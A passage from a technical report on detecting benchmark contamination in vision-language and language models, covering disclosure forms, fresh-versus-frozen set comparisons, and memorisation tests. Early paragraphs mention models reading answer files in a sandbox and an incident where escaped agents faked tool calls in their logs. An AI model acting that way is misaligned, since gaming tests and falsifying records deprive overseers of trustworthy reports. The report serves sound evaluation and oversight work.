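Keeping a test set private doesn't help if the model can open the answer file. In the Claude runs on ShapeCodeBench, the image folder that Claude could read may also have held the metadata files with the correct programs. Kumar doesn't state whether it did, and the run records he lists include no log of the files the model opened. There is no evidence that Claude read an answer, and its lack of exact matches suggests that it copied none. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Kumar attached the image to the request and started the model in a temporary folder.

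A safer setup copies each image into an empty folder under a random name and keeps the answers on another machine. With a name like `easy_0007.png`, a model with access to the public generator could infer which seed to use. The evaluator should also block web access and save a log of every command.

Logs are weaker evidence once a model has escaped its sandbox, because it may be able to alter them. In the July 2026 incident described earlier, investigators estimated that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the sandbox from outside as well, for example by recording network traffic at its edge.

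### A disclosure form for each score

Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a four-field form with every score. The *strata* field gives results for subgroups of items, such as difficulty levels. The *elicitation* field covers how the evaluator ran the model, including the software, the computing budget and the number of attempts. The *contamination controls* field lists each of the five routes by which answers can leak as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The *regeneration* field records whether others can make new items.

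"Unknown" is a valid answer because an outside evaluator often can't inspect a company's training data. The evaluator should explain why the answer is unknown, for example because nobody outside the company could know or because nobody checked.

In the acquired route, the model gets the answer during the test from the test environment, from the web, or from somewhere it can reach only by breaking out. The evaluator can mark this route as controlled only if every channel that applies is controlled. Controlling breakouts requires outside monitoring.

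To test their categories, Angulo and colleagues selected 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party reports. Two outside coders judged how fully each document covered eight points about the first capability score it reported. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, the coders' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight points. A kappa of 0 means coders agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

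Some of these low values are misleading. The coders gave the same rating for derivative contamination on 79 percent of documents, but kappa was 0.00 because almost every rating was "absent". The disagreement about acquired contamination was more serious, because in ten of the 18 remaining disputes the coders differed on whether the category applied at all. Angulo and colleagues wrote the rule for the acquired route in response, and nobody has tested it yet.

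After an author resolved the disputes, 38 documents remained in the audit. Of these, 39 percent fully reported results by subgroup, 13 percent fully reported elicitation details, and 11 percent fully reported regeneration status. None addressed all five contamination routes. The low agreement between coders makes these percentages rough, but it doesn't necessarily mean the form is hard to fill in, because evaluators know how they ran their own tests, while the coders had to infer it.

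For Claude Opus 4.7's foreground overlap of 0.461 on ShapeCodeBench, at maximum effort, Kumar's paper supports these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Three difficulty tiers of 50 items, with results for each |
| Elicitation | Claude Code, version not stated; no worked examples; limit of 2,400 seconds per item; two retries allowed |
| Direct contamination | Unknown: no training cutoff to compare with the set's release date |
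| Derivative contamination | Not applicable: the scenes have no source material |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: the answers don't depend on later events |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled: no comparison with altered or regenerated items |
| Acquired contamination | Unknown: location of the answer files not stated; no network limits, log review or outside monitoring reported |
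| Regeneration | Code and seeds public; new seeds give a new set |

Kumar could fill in part of the acquired entry by stating where the metadata files were. The whole entry would still be "unknown", because nobody can add outside monitoring to a run that has ended.

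## Comparing a published set with a freshly generated one

An outside evaluator who has to enter "unknown" for direct contamination on the disclosure form can still use a generator to look for the effect of a leak. After the model's training has ended, the evaluator generates a fresh set from unused seeds and compares the model's scores on it with its scores on the published set, called the frozen set. A model that remembers frozen items should score higher on the frozen set.

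Talwar (2026) proves in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on items the model may have trained on can estimate its true accuracy only if a small number of cases make up most of what the model will face. Otherwise, the evaluator needs new items. A transit agency's chatbot might meet this condition, because so many riders ask what a monthly pass costs that a correct answer is valuable even if the chatbot memorized it. A good generator spreads its items over far more possibilities, so an evaluator can't infer anything about the rest from a model's recall of a few hundred.

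### Running the comparison

1. Before running anything, write down which models and which score the test will use, the smallest advantage worth detecting, and the number of fresh items.
2. After the model's release, draw fresh seeds from a range that neither the frozen set nor any practice data uses.
3. Generate the fresh items with the same code and settings, and with the same number of items per template and difficulty level as the frozen set.
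4. Run both sets in mixed order, with the same prompt, image size, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and with web access blocked.
5. Apply the same scorer to both and report the frozen score minus the fresh score, with a 95 percent interval.

A model with web access can look up published answers but not fresh ones, which would produce a gap in scores between the two sets even if nothing leaked in training. Mixing the order of published and fresh questions protects the comparison if a company changes the model behind its interface halfway through.

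*RoboGaze* (2026) tests whether models detect failures in generated robot videos. One block of its clips dates from after every tested model was released and first accessed by the evaluators, so none of the models can have trained on those clips.

*ArgGYM* (2026), a text benchmark about weighing conflicting arguments, shows how to make the third step easy. Its frozen set has 1,440 items, two for each of 720 combinations of task and settings. Its generators are separate from the frozen set and can produce new items for the same 720 combinations.

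### QEncodeBench's 126 fresh items

*QEncodeBench* (Che, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a clean example of the test on text. The model must write a quantum circuit, a program for a quantum computer, that marks every solution to a logic or graph puzzle. A verifier checks accepted circuits on every possible input, so lenient scoring is not a concern. The frozen core set has 480 items, and fresh sets use a separate range of seeds.

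The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's circuits that were correct, with and without its reasoning mode. The last two columns are calculated from the scores and the set sizes.

| | Frozen (480 items) | Fresh (126 items) | Frozen minus fresh | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 45.4 | 52.4 | −7.0 | −16.8 to +2.8 |
| Without reasoning | 10.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 | −5.3 to +6.3 |

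The interval comes from the standard formula for the difference between two proportions, where *p* is a score written as a fraction and *n* is the number of items:

```
standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )
95% interval   = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × standard error
```

Che and colleagues concluded that they had detected no advantage for the frozen set because the intervals around the frozen and fresh scores overlap. An interval on the difference between the scores is a better basis, because two separate 95 percent intervals can overlap even when the difference is larger than chance would explain.

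The conclusion is right, but the test could have missed a sizable leak. With sets of 480 and 126 items and scores near 50 percent, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 10 points either way. A true advantage of 5 points would have had only about a 17 percent chance of being statistically significant. For an 80 percent chance, the advantage would have to reach 14 points.

The frozen items came out with the paper in September 2026, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash had presumably never seen them, and a gap near zero is unsurprising. The result is mainly useful as a baseline for models trained after that release.

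### How many items the test needs

For two sets of equal size, the number of items per set is

```
n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²
```

where *d* is the advantage to detect, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detection. For a score near 50 percent and an advantage of 5 points, this gives about 1,570 items per set.

| Advantage to detect | Items per set, equal sizes | Fresh items needed with 480 frozen ones |
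|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | No number is enough |
| 5 points | 1,570 | No number is enough |
| 10 points | 390 | 330 |
| 15 points | 170 | 110 |

Fresh items take little effort to generate, but the size of the frozen set is fixed at release. A small frozen set may be slightly easy or hard by chance, and adding fresh items doesn't remove that uncertainty. Even with unlimited fresh items, this method can detect a 5-point advantage only if the frozen set has at least 785 items. *ArgGYM*'s 1,440 items would be enough when compared with about 1,730 fresh ones. With ShapeCodeBench's 150 items, the smallest detectable advantage would be about 11 points, however many fresh items were used.

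Those figures assume a score near 50 percent. Far fewer items are needed to detect a leak when the scoring is so strict that models almost never succeed by skill. GPT-5.5 exactly matched only 2.7 percent of ShapeCodeBench's pictures, but a model that had memorized the published programs would match far more. Detecting a rise from 2.7 to 7.7 percent takes about 310 items per set.

A model that scores 90 percent on fresh items can gain at most 10 points from memorizing the entire frozen set. If a model recalls some frozen items perfectly and otherwise performs as it does on fresh ones, the share it recalls is the gap between its frozen and fresh scores divided by its error rate on fresh items. A 5-point gap then means the model recalls 10 percent of the frozen items if its fresh score is 50 percent, but half of them if its fresh score is 90 percent. By the same calculation, the QEncodeBench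 results are compatible with recall of up to about 6 percent of the frozen items with reasoning and 7 percent without.

### When one set is harder than the other

If the fresh items are harder, the score will drop even without a leak. Chen and colleagues therefore include stability of complexity among their criteria for regenerated benchmarks. They choose a measure of difficulty, compute it for each generated set, and take the variance across sets. A low variance means the sets are about equally hard. For drawings of shapes, the measure might combine the number of shapes, their sizes and how much they overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are hard to find and rarely carry over from one field to another.

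When the frozen items come from a source other than the generator, the builder needs to compare their average difficulty with that of the generated sets, as well as check that the variance is low. Suppose a builder takes 500 textbook problems and generates ten new versions of the set, all equally hard but all harder than the textbook. The variance is zero, yet every model will do worse on the new versions than on the original.

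Even careful replication by hand can change a test set's difficulty. Talwar describes how researchers built new test sets for well-known image-classification benchmarks by repeating the original procedure. Models scored noticeably lower on the new photographs but mostly kept their ranking. Researchers have attributed the drop to differences between the photographs, not to years of reuse of the old ones. With a generator, researchers can avoid much of this problem by rerunning the same code, as long as the code and the drawing library haven't changed.

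The two sets can still differ in their mix of items. QEncodeBench's core set has six kinds of puzzle, and the reasoning model's scores on them range from 12.9 to 65.7 percent. Its overall score is 45.4 percent, but the plain average of the six scores is 46.5 percent, because some kinds are more common in the set than others. The model would therefore score about one point higher on a fresh set with equal numbers of each kind, even if no individual item were easier. The difference would be larger if the fresh set contained few vertex-cover puzzles, the hardest kind for this model.

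Matching the parameters removes most of this problem. For each frozen item, the generator makes a fresh item with the same template, number of objects, size range and amount of overlap, but new positions and colors. The evaluator compares the model's results pair by pair. Matching also makes the test more sensitive, because differences between easy and hard templates no longer add noise. Based on the reasoning model's scores on QEncodeBench, matching only puzzle type and difficulty would cut the number of items needed by about a quarter.

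When the evaluator can't match the parameters, an older model can serve as a control. Suppose a new model scores 70 percent on the frozen set and 62 on the fresh one, while a model released before the frozen set scores 52 and 46. The older model can't have trained on the frozen items, so its 6-point gap must come from difficulty or chance. The remaining 2 points of the new model's 8-point gap might be due to memory. Subtracting one gap from another adds noise, so this design can require up to twice as many items. The two models should also be of similar ability, since a model that gets nearly everything wrong will show little gap even if the difficulty changes a lot.

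### DynaMath and variants of a single question

Another way to test for memorization is to vary one question at a time. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this for text by turning grade-school word problems into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers.

In *DYNAMATH*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) did the same for mathematics questions with pictures. They wrote 501 Python programs, one per question, and used each to generate ten versions of its question, 5,010 in all. One program draws the graph of an absolute-value function, which has a sharp corner, and the question is whether the function is differentiable at zero. The answer is no if the corner is at zero and yes if the program has shifted it elsewhere.

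Zou and colleagues report two scores. Average-case accuracy is the percentage of all 5,010 versions that a model gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the percentage of the 501 questions for which the model gets all ten versions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main comparison, scored 64.8 percent on average and 35.3 percent in the worst case.

Random errors can account for part of the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy. If a model can solve every question but gets each version wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, its average-case accuracy will be 95 percent, but its worst-case accuracy will be 60 percent with 10 versions per question and 36 percent with 20. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when the number of versions per question is the same.

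Slips don't explain all of the DynaMath results, however. When Zou and colleagues asked four models the same questions five times, the repeated answers matched the first 92 to 99 percent of the time. For 21.8 percent of the questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but failed others every time. In the absolute-value question, it usually answered that the corner was at zero even when the graph showed it elsewhere.

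That kind of inconsistency can have causes other than leakage. In a sample of Claude's failures, Zou and colleagues attributed 33.1 percent to misreading the figure, 26.6 percent to faulty reasoning and 18.9 percent to calculation errors. They suspect that random numbers make the calculations harder. A textbook author might give a right triangle shorter sides of 3 and 4 so that the longest is 5, while a generator might pick 3 and 7, which makes the longest side about 7.616.

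Repeating the same answer when the picture changes is better evidence of memorization. Zou and colleagues found this in about seven of the 171 questions they examined (4.1 percent). In one case, Claude usually gave the period of a wave as 2π, whatever the graph showed. But 2π is the period of the ordinary sine function, so the model may have relied on the most familiar case without having seen the test question.

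Zou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a deliberate leak, putting worked examples in the prompt before asking a question. Showing three other versions of the question raised GPT-4o's score from 64.5 to 65.3 percent and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 53.7 to 57.4 percent. Showing the exact question raised the scores much more, to 73.1 and 77.0 percent. Comparing a published set with a fresh one relies on this difference. However, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, examples in a prompt are only a rough substitute for training.

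Later papers have used DynaMath much like a fixed benchmark. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) and *H-OPD* (2026), which both present training methods, describe it as a set of 5,010 questions. Generating a new set would guard against leaks for most questions but not all. About 7 percent of the programs can produce ten versions or fewer, so running them with a new seed will often repeat an old item. The evaluator should also treat all versions of a question as one group when computing the confidence interval, since ten versions of one question carry less information than ten unrelated questions.

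### A 20-point drop with two possible causes

In *DynaSolidGeo*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) applied the DynaMath approach to solid geometry, which made up only 3 percent of DynaMath. They turned 503 questions from Chinese university entrance exams, competitions and training books into programs. Each program changes the labels and lengths in the text and the viewing angle of the picture. They generated three versions of every question and compared the scores with those on the originals.

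Every model did worse on the new versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 20.4 points, followed by InternVL3.5-8B with 17.6. With 503 originals and 1,509 new versions, chance can't explain a drop of 20 points. Wu and colleagues take it as a sign of possible contamination and memorization.

Leakage is a plausible explanation for lower scores on the new versions, because the originals come from public exams and books. But the new versions may also be harder. A random camera angle may hide important edges that an exam's author would choose to show, and random lengths can make the arithmetic messier. Harder questions would lower every model's score, although widespread leakage could do the same.

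Wu and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length had smaller drops, and they suggest that such training discourages memorization. These models may instead be better at messy arithmetic. That explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote only about 1,000 tokens per answer compared with 8,500 for GPT-5, but not InternVL3.5-8B, which wrote nearly 14,000 and still dropped sharply.

Two further comparisons would help separate the causes. The first is to change only the camera angle and keep the original numbers, then change only the numbers and keep the original angle. The entrance exams run from 2014 to 2025, so the second is to look separately at questions too recent for an older model to have trained on. If the model's score drops just as much on those questions, memorization is probably not the main cause.

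### Pelicans, bicycles and 47 other combinations

Researchers can also write new variants of a benchmark that has only one item. Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, introduced the drawing prompt from the first section, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. Willison chose the subject partly because he was fairly sure no SVG files of it existed for models to train on. The prompt has since become famous, which gives AI companies a reason to train their models for it.

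To test this, Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combined eight animals with six vehicles in July 2026 to make 48 prompts, including Willison's. Seven models drew each prompt three times, making 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. That alone doesn't rule out special training, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore fitted a regression to separate the difficulty of each combination from each company's overall drawing ability, and used it to estimate whether any company did better than expected on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together.

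Only one of these 21 estimates, a boost of 0.27 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles in general, was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about one. The largest boost on the exact combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, with a *p*-value of 0.12. That corresponds to an interval from about −0.1 to +0.8 on the five-point scale. With three drawings per prompt, the test could easily have missed a moderate boost.

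The judge adds further uncertainty. Castillo did not check how consistently it rated the same drawing, and he did little to align its ratings with human judgment. The judge also comes from the same family as one of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Terra. A bias toward one company's style shouldn't matter much, since it would raise that company's scores on all 48 prompts. Random rating errors would matter more, because they would make a real boost harder to detect.

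The regression also can't detect a boost that all seven companies share equally, because it compares each company with the average of the seven. If all seven had trained on pelicans riding bicycles to the same extent, the combination would appear easier to draw. The low rank makes a large shared boost less likely, but a model from before October 2024 would be a better control.

Castillo points out that the test also can't detect whether a company has trained its model to draw animals on vehicles in general, because the model's scores would rise across the whole grid. He considers this more plausible than training on pelicans alone and notes that Google DeepMind openly works on SVG drawing.

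### What a gap of zero rules out

Comparing frozen and fresh test sets also fails to detect training on other scenes from the same generator. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million scenes from a benchmark's generator, using neither the frozen seeds nor the fresh ones. Both test sets will resemble the training data equally, so the gap between their scores will be zero even if this training has raised both by 30 points. This is distributional contamination, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likens to muscle memory.

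A gap near zero therefore means only that any advantage from memorizing the frozen items was too small for the test to detect. For QEncodeBench with reasoning, the evaluator could report that an advantage above about 3 points is unlikely, but would still enter "unknown" for distributional contamination on the disclosure form.

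## Testing a model for memorised images and questions

Comparing a model's scores on a published set and a fresh one measures how much a leak raises the score. Other tests look for the leak itself, either by searching the training data for the items or by checking whether the model behaves as if it remembers them. Researchers developed most of these tests for photographs and exam questions, which are hard to replace. Several give misleading results on generated items, because a model can predict template wording without having seen the benchmark.

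| Test | Sign of a leak | Access needed | Use on generated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus overlap search | A training document matches the item | Training data | Good if it compares scene descriptions |
| Token likelihood | The item's text is unusually predictable to the model | Token probabilities | Only on details set by the seed, with fresh items as a baseline |
| Item order | The items are more predictable in their published order | Token probabilities | Good if the builder shuffles the set before release |
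| Text completion | The model finishes a cut-off question word for word | Text output | Poor, because the template gives away the ending |
| Option reconstruction | The model reproduces a hidden wrong option | Text output | Poor if a simple rule produces the options |
| Text-only accuracy | The model answers without the picture | Text output | Poor, because many items share one question |
| Reordered options | The score falls when the options move | Text output | Weak, and only for multiple choice |
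| Altered images | The model gives the old answer to a changed picture | Text output | Good, because the generator can make exact changes |

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test items, but outsiders can do this only with public data. In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three popular VLM benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three public training sets. The largest was a 100-million-image subset of LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They counted a benchmark image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to any training image was above 0.9. For each match, they then used GPT-4 to check whether the training image's caption revealed the answer to the benchmark question.

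Among the nine pairs of benchmark and training set, the highest overlap was 84.46 percent for images alone and 33.13 percent for images with a revealing caption. The second figure is more worrying because a caption can give a model answers that the image alone doesn't, such as how many chairs are in a photograph. Both figures could be higher for real models, which train on far more than 100 million images.

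Leakage estimates could also be too high, because similar images aren't always copies. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for near-matches to the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. One embedding network flagged 19.8 percent of the images and a stricter one flagged 4.2 percent. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged under the strict setting and found that the matches were the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. They also searched for 2,000 paintings as a control and found no matches, but paintings don't resemble X-rays, so this control couldn't have revealed false matches between similar scans. Program-generated benchmarks could have the same problem, because scenes from one generator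 resemble each other at least as much as chest X-rays do.

Matching text alone is no better. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) points out that "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated images, while the same image often appears in several datasets with different questions. Its filter therefore removes a training example only if both the image and the text match a test item. For generated items, the template text matches every time, so whether the filter removes an example depends entirely on the images. Comparing scene descriptions, as described earlier, is more reliable when the training data includes them.

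### Likelihood and the order of the items

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and text it has trained on tends to get higher probabilities. This pattern is of limited use for detecting leaks in VLMs. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open VLM, on several benchmarks. Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the text becomes harder to predict. It was 1.45 on training questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, and 1.44 on MMStar. Training to follow instructions had made all such text easy to predict, so low perplexity did not indicate a leak.

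Comparing several models doesn't necessarily reveal leakage. Xu and colleagues looked for models with unusually high scores on Min-K%++, a likelihood measure that focuses on the least predictable tokens. Several medical benchmarks seemed to have leaked. But when they added BLIP-2, an older general model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical questions, it looked just as contaminated on SLAKE, because the models' scores differed for reasons unrelated to leakage.

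*MMBench-Live* (2026) compares a model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a reworded version. This avoids comparing different models, but according to the paper, it mainly detects memorised text and can't identify a leaked image.

Fresh items are a better baseline for generated benchmarks because they have the same templates as the published ones. The evaluator should compare the model's loss only on tokens that depend on the seed, such as the coordinates in a ShapeCodeBench program. This could detect smaller leaks than accuracy can, since in Schaeffer's experiments it took far fewer copies of the test to change the loss than to change the score.

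Another likelihood test uses the order of the items. If a model trained on a benchmark's file, the items may be more predictable to it in their published order than in a random one. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 random shuffles:

```
p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely
         as the published order) / 10,001
```

For Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, *p* was 0.0005, which corresponds to four such shuffles. The effect disappeared when the test started from an arbitrary order instead of the published one, and two older general models showed no effect. This is fairly good evidence that Qwen2.5-VL had been trained on the file. A low *p* is weaker evidence of memorisation on PathVQA, a pathology benchmark that groups questions by the slide they came from. A model can use one question about a slide to predict the next, even if it was never trained on them. LLaVA-OneVision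 had a *p* of 0.002 on PathVQA, and BLIP-2 had 0.0016.

A generated benchmark can avoid this problem. Its seeds are independent, so if the builder shuffles the items before publishing them, their order contains no information. A model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to other orders was therefore probably trained on the file. The test can still miss a leak if the model's developer reshuffled the items before training.

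### Tests that look for a remembered picture

Some tests try to establish whether a particular image was in the training data, whatever the question. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) corrupts the image and measures how much the model's internal representation changes, since corruption affects the representation differently for images the model was trained on than for other images. If the model's internals are not accessible, the method compares its text responses instead. *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) inserts an unrelated object into the image and collects repeated descriptions from the model. If the model was trained on the image, its descriptions should stay closer to the original content and mention the new object less often.

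Reported successes for this kind of test may be misleading. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) trained a classifier to separate the "training" and "non-training" images in existing test collections using visual features alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.949, meaning it would rank a random training image above a random non-training one about 95 percent of the time. The two groups looked different, so a test could separate them without detecting memorisation. Comparing published items with fresh ones from the same generator avoids this problem.

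### Completing questions and answer options

In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the start of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) applies this test to seven language models using MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to have memorised 31.5 percent of those with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5 percent of those with at least 25 left. Short endings are easier to guess. Given the first 80 percent of each problem from a 2026 contest, the models completed 6.2 percent word for word, even though the contest was held after all seven were released. Such problems often end with a stock request like "Find m+n."

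Question endings are even easier to guess in a templated benchmark. A model given "What color is the leftmost" will probably output "shape?" whether or not the item was in its training data.

The test also misses real leaks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models started from Qwen2.5-Math, and an earlier study found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math reproduced 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems exactly. After further training, the distilled models recalled almost nothing that models from other families didn't also recall. Anand suggests that a model may still benefit from leaked problems after losing the ability to recite them, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

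Memorisation tests on VLMs can be hard to interpret. Song and colleagues hid a word in each image caption and asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to fill it in. It got 24 percent right on COCO captions, but the image often showed the missing thing, so the model could have answered from the image rather than from memory. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, gave three leading models the image and the first 35 percent of each question. They usually didn't try to continue the text faithfully, so their failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that they hadn't memorised it.

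A variation for multiple-choice benchmarks asks the model to reproduce a missing wrong option, because in principle its exact wording can't be worked out, as the correct option often can. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used this test to check FLAME, their system for generating text questions from textbooks. They used only questions with short or numerical options, hid one wrong option, and showed the model the question and the options before the hidden one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option much less often on FLAME's three new benchmarks than on three older ones.

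The models sometimes guessed the missing option correctly even on new questions, which they could not have memorized. Islam and colleagues suspect that some options follow a pattern. If the first three options are 10, 20 and 30, for example, 40 is an obvious guess. The higher rates on the older benchmarks could therefore reflect leakage, more predictable options, or both. Generated visual puzzles are especially prone to this problem. In I-RAVEN, every combination of the changed attributes appears once, so seven of the eight options determine the last one. The test would need fresh items from the same generator as a baseline.

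Another test, for long answers, is to measure how much a model's sampled answers vary. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, sampled 50 solutions per problem from a language model trained on test questions. On leaked questions, the samples stayed close to the solution the model produces when it always picks the most likely token, while samples on other questions varied much more. This might work for ShapeCodeBench programs, but not for one-word answers, which look the same whether the model recalls them or works them out.

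### MM-Detect and the order of the options

Song and colleagues designed MM-Detect, first posted in 2024, specifically for VLMs. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so the correct one always changes position. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" should do worse. For captions, it translates the text into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, and then hides a word in both versions. A model that can fill the gap only in the original wording was probably trained on that caption.

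The method was tested on a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions added to its training data. The leak raised the model's score by about 9 points on average. Shuffling the options then lowered that score by 2.1 to 3.4 points, but barely changed the clean model's. The leak had also raised the score on the shuffled questions by about 6 points, probably because the model had mostly learned the content of the answers rather than their positions. The test therefore detected the leak but greatly understated its size.

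The team then tested 12 public models on five benchmarks and reported leakage in many of them. Some of these findings are weak. They call a drop of 0.2 points on multiple-choice questions "minor" leakage, but with 1,000 to 2,000 questions per set, a drop that small could easily be chance. They class Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.4-point drop on the ScienceQA test set as "partial" leakage. According to their figures, 12.4 percent of its answers went from right to wrong and 10.0 percent from wrong to right, which gives a 95 percent interval of −4.9 to +0.1 points for the change. Its 5.3-point drop on the ScienceQA training questions is too large to be chance, but it could come from a preference for certain answer positions.

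MM-Detect also includes a text-only test. Song and colleagues gave MMStar questions, without pictures, to the language models inside several VLMs and told them to say "I don't know" if unsure. For LLaMA2-7B, this instruction cut accuracy from 44.8 to 25.6 percent, so many of the original correct answers were probably guesses. The rest may reflect shortcuts like those used by the question-only baselines described earlier.

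For many generated benchmarks, a low text-only score doesn't rule out a leak. The question "What color is the leftmost shape?" may appear in thousands of items, with eight different answers among them, so a model that has memorized every item still needs the picture to pick the right answer.

### Training two models on the test

Each of these tests is worth little until it has caught a model known to have trained on the items, called a positive control. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, made positive controls from two open VLMs, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained copies of each on the test items of either MMStar or RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday photographs, for one, two or three epochs (passes through the data). They trained some copies with standard fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own parameters,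 and others with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added parameters.

Their own test changes the picture so that the correct answer changes too. Suppose a photograph shows a 35 mph speed limit sign, and the question asks for the speed limit. The method picks another answer option at random, say 45, and GPT-4o describes a version of the scene in which that answer is correct. An image generator then redraws the photograph from the description, using the outlines of the original to keep the layout. The model should now answer 45, but it may still answer 35 if it recalls the original item.

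People checked the altered images and removed those with no clear answer, leaving 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and 495 of MMStar's 1,500. The test flags a model if it scores lower on the altered images than on the originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMStar.

| Model | Training on the test | Original images | Altered images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
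| | LoRA, 1 epoch | 52.5 | 44.2 | −8.3 |
| | LoRA, 3 epochs | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
| | Standard, 1 epoch | 41.8 | 33.3 | −8.5 |
| | Standard, 3 epochs | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| | LoRA, 1 epoch | 78.4 | 71.3 | −7.1 |
| | LoRA, 3 epochs | 96.0 | 63.6 | −32.3 |
| | Standard, 1 epoch | 89.9 | 60.4 | −29.5 |
| | Standard, 3 epochs | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

The test flagged every contaminated model and neither clean one. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for some runs, but the direction is always the same. The test also worked when the models had trained on reworded questions, when the test items were part of a mixture of six benchmarks, and when the model was a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

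### The tests that missed the leak

Park and colleagues ran several existing tests on the same models. All of them gave misleading results for at least some models on MMStar.

| Test | What a leak should do | What happened on MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only accuracy | Raise it above the clean model's | It fell from 19.4 to 8.7 percent for LLaVA after three epochs of standard fine-tuning |
| Rotated options, all rotations must be right | Make the score fall more than the clean model's | It missed LLaVA after two and three epochs of LoRA |
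| Wrong options replaced with answers to unrelated questions | Lower the score, although the questions are easier | All six contaminated LLaVA models improved, by 1 to 21 points |
| Likelihood of the original order | Lower the *p*-value | It was 0.006 for the clean Qwen2-VL and above 0.06 for every contaminated LLaVA |
| Question completion | Raise the rate of correct completions | It was 13.8 percent for the clean Qwen2-VL and at most 3.1 percent for the contaminated ones |
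| Reproduction of hidden options | Raise the match rate | It was 14.5 percent for the clean LLaVA and at most 12.7 percent for the contaminated ones |

The completion results made the contaminated models look cleaner than the originals, presumably because fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answer and not the question. A model can learn that a particular picture goes with "B" without learning to recite the question.

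### Weaknesses of the altered-image test

The altered MMStar images were much easier than the originals. Park and colleagues show one case in which a barely legible traffic sign became large and clear. The easier images explain why the clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points, and they make the test less sensitive. A leak that cut that gain to 5 points would have greatly affected the model's answers, but the model would still pass the test because its score didn't drop. Comparing the change with a clean model's would reveal the leak, but nobody has a clean copy of a closed model.

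On RealWorldQA, by contrast, the rule could wrongly flag a clean model. The clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points, or four images out of 440, so chance could have turned the gain into a drop, and the rule makes no allowance for this. Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two other models on this benchmark, and none of the scores dropped. The researchers treat this as confirmation that the method passes clean models, but they only assumed that these four were clean.

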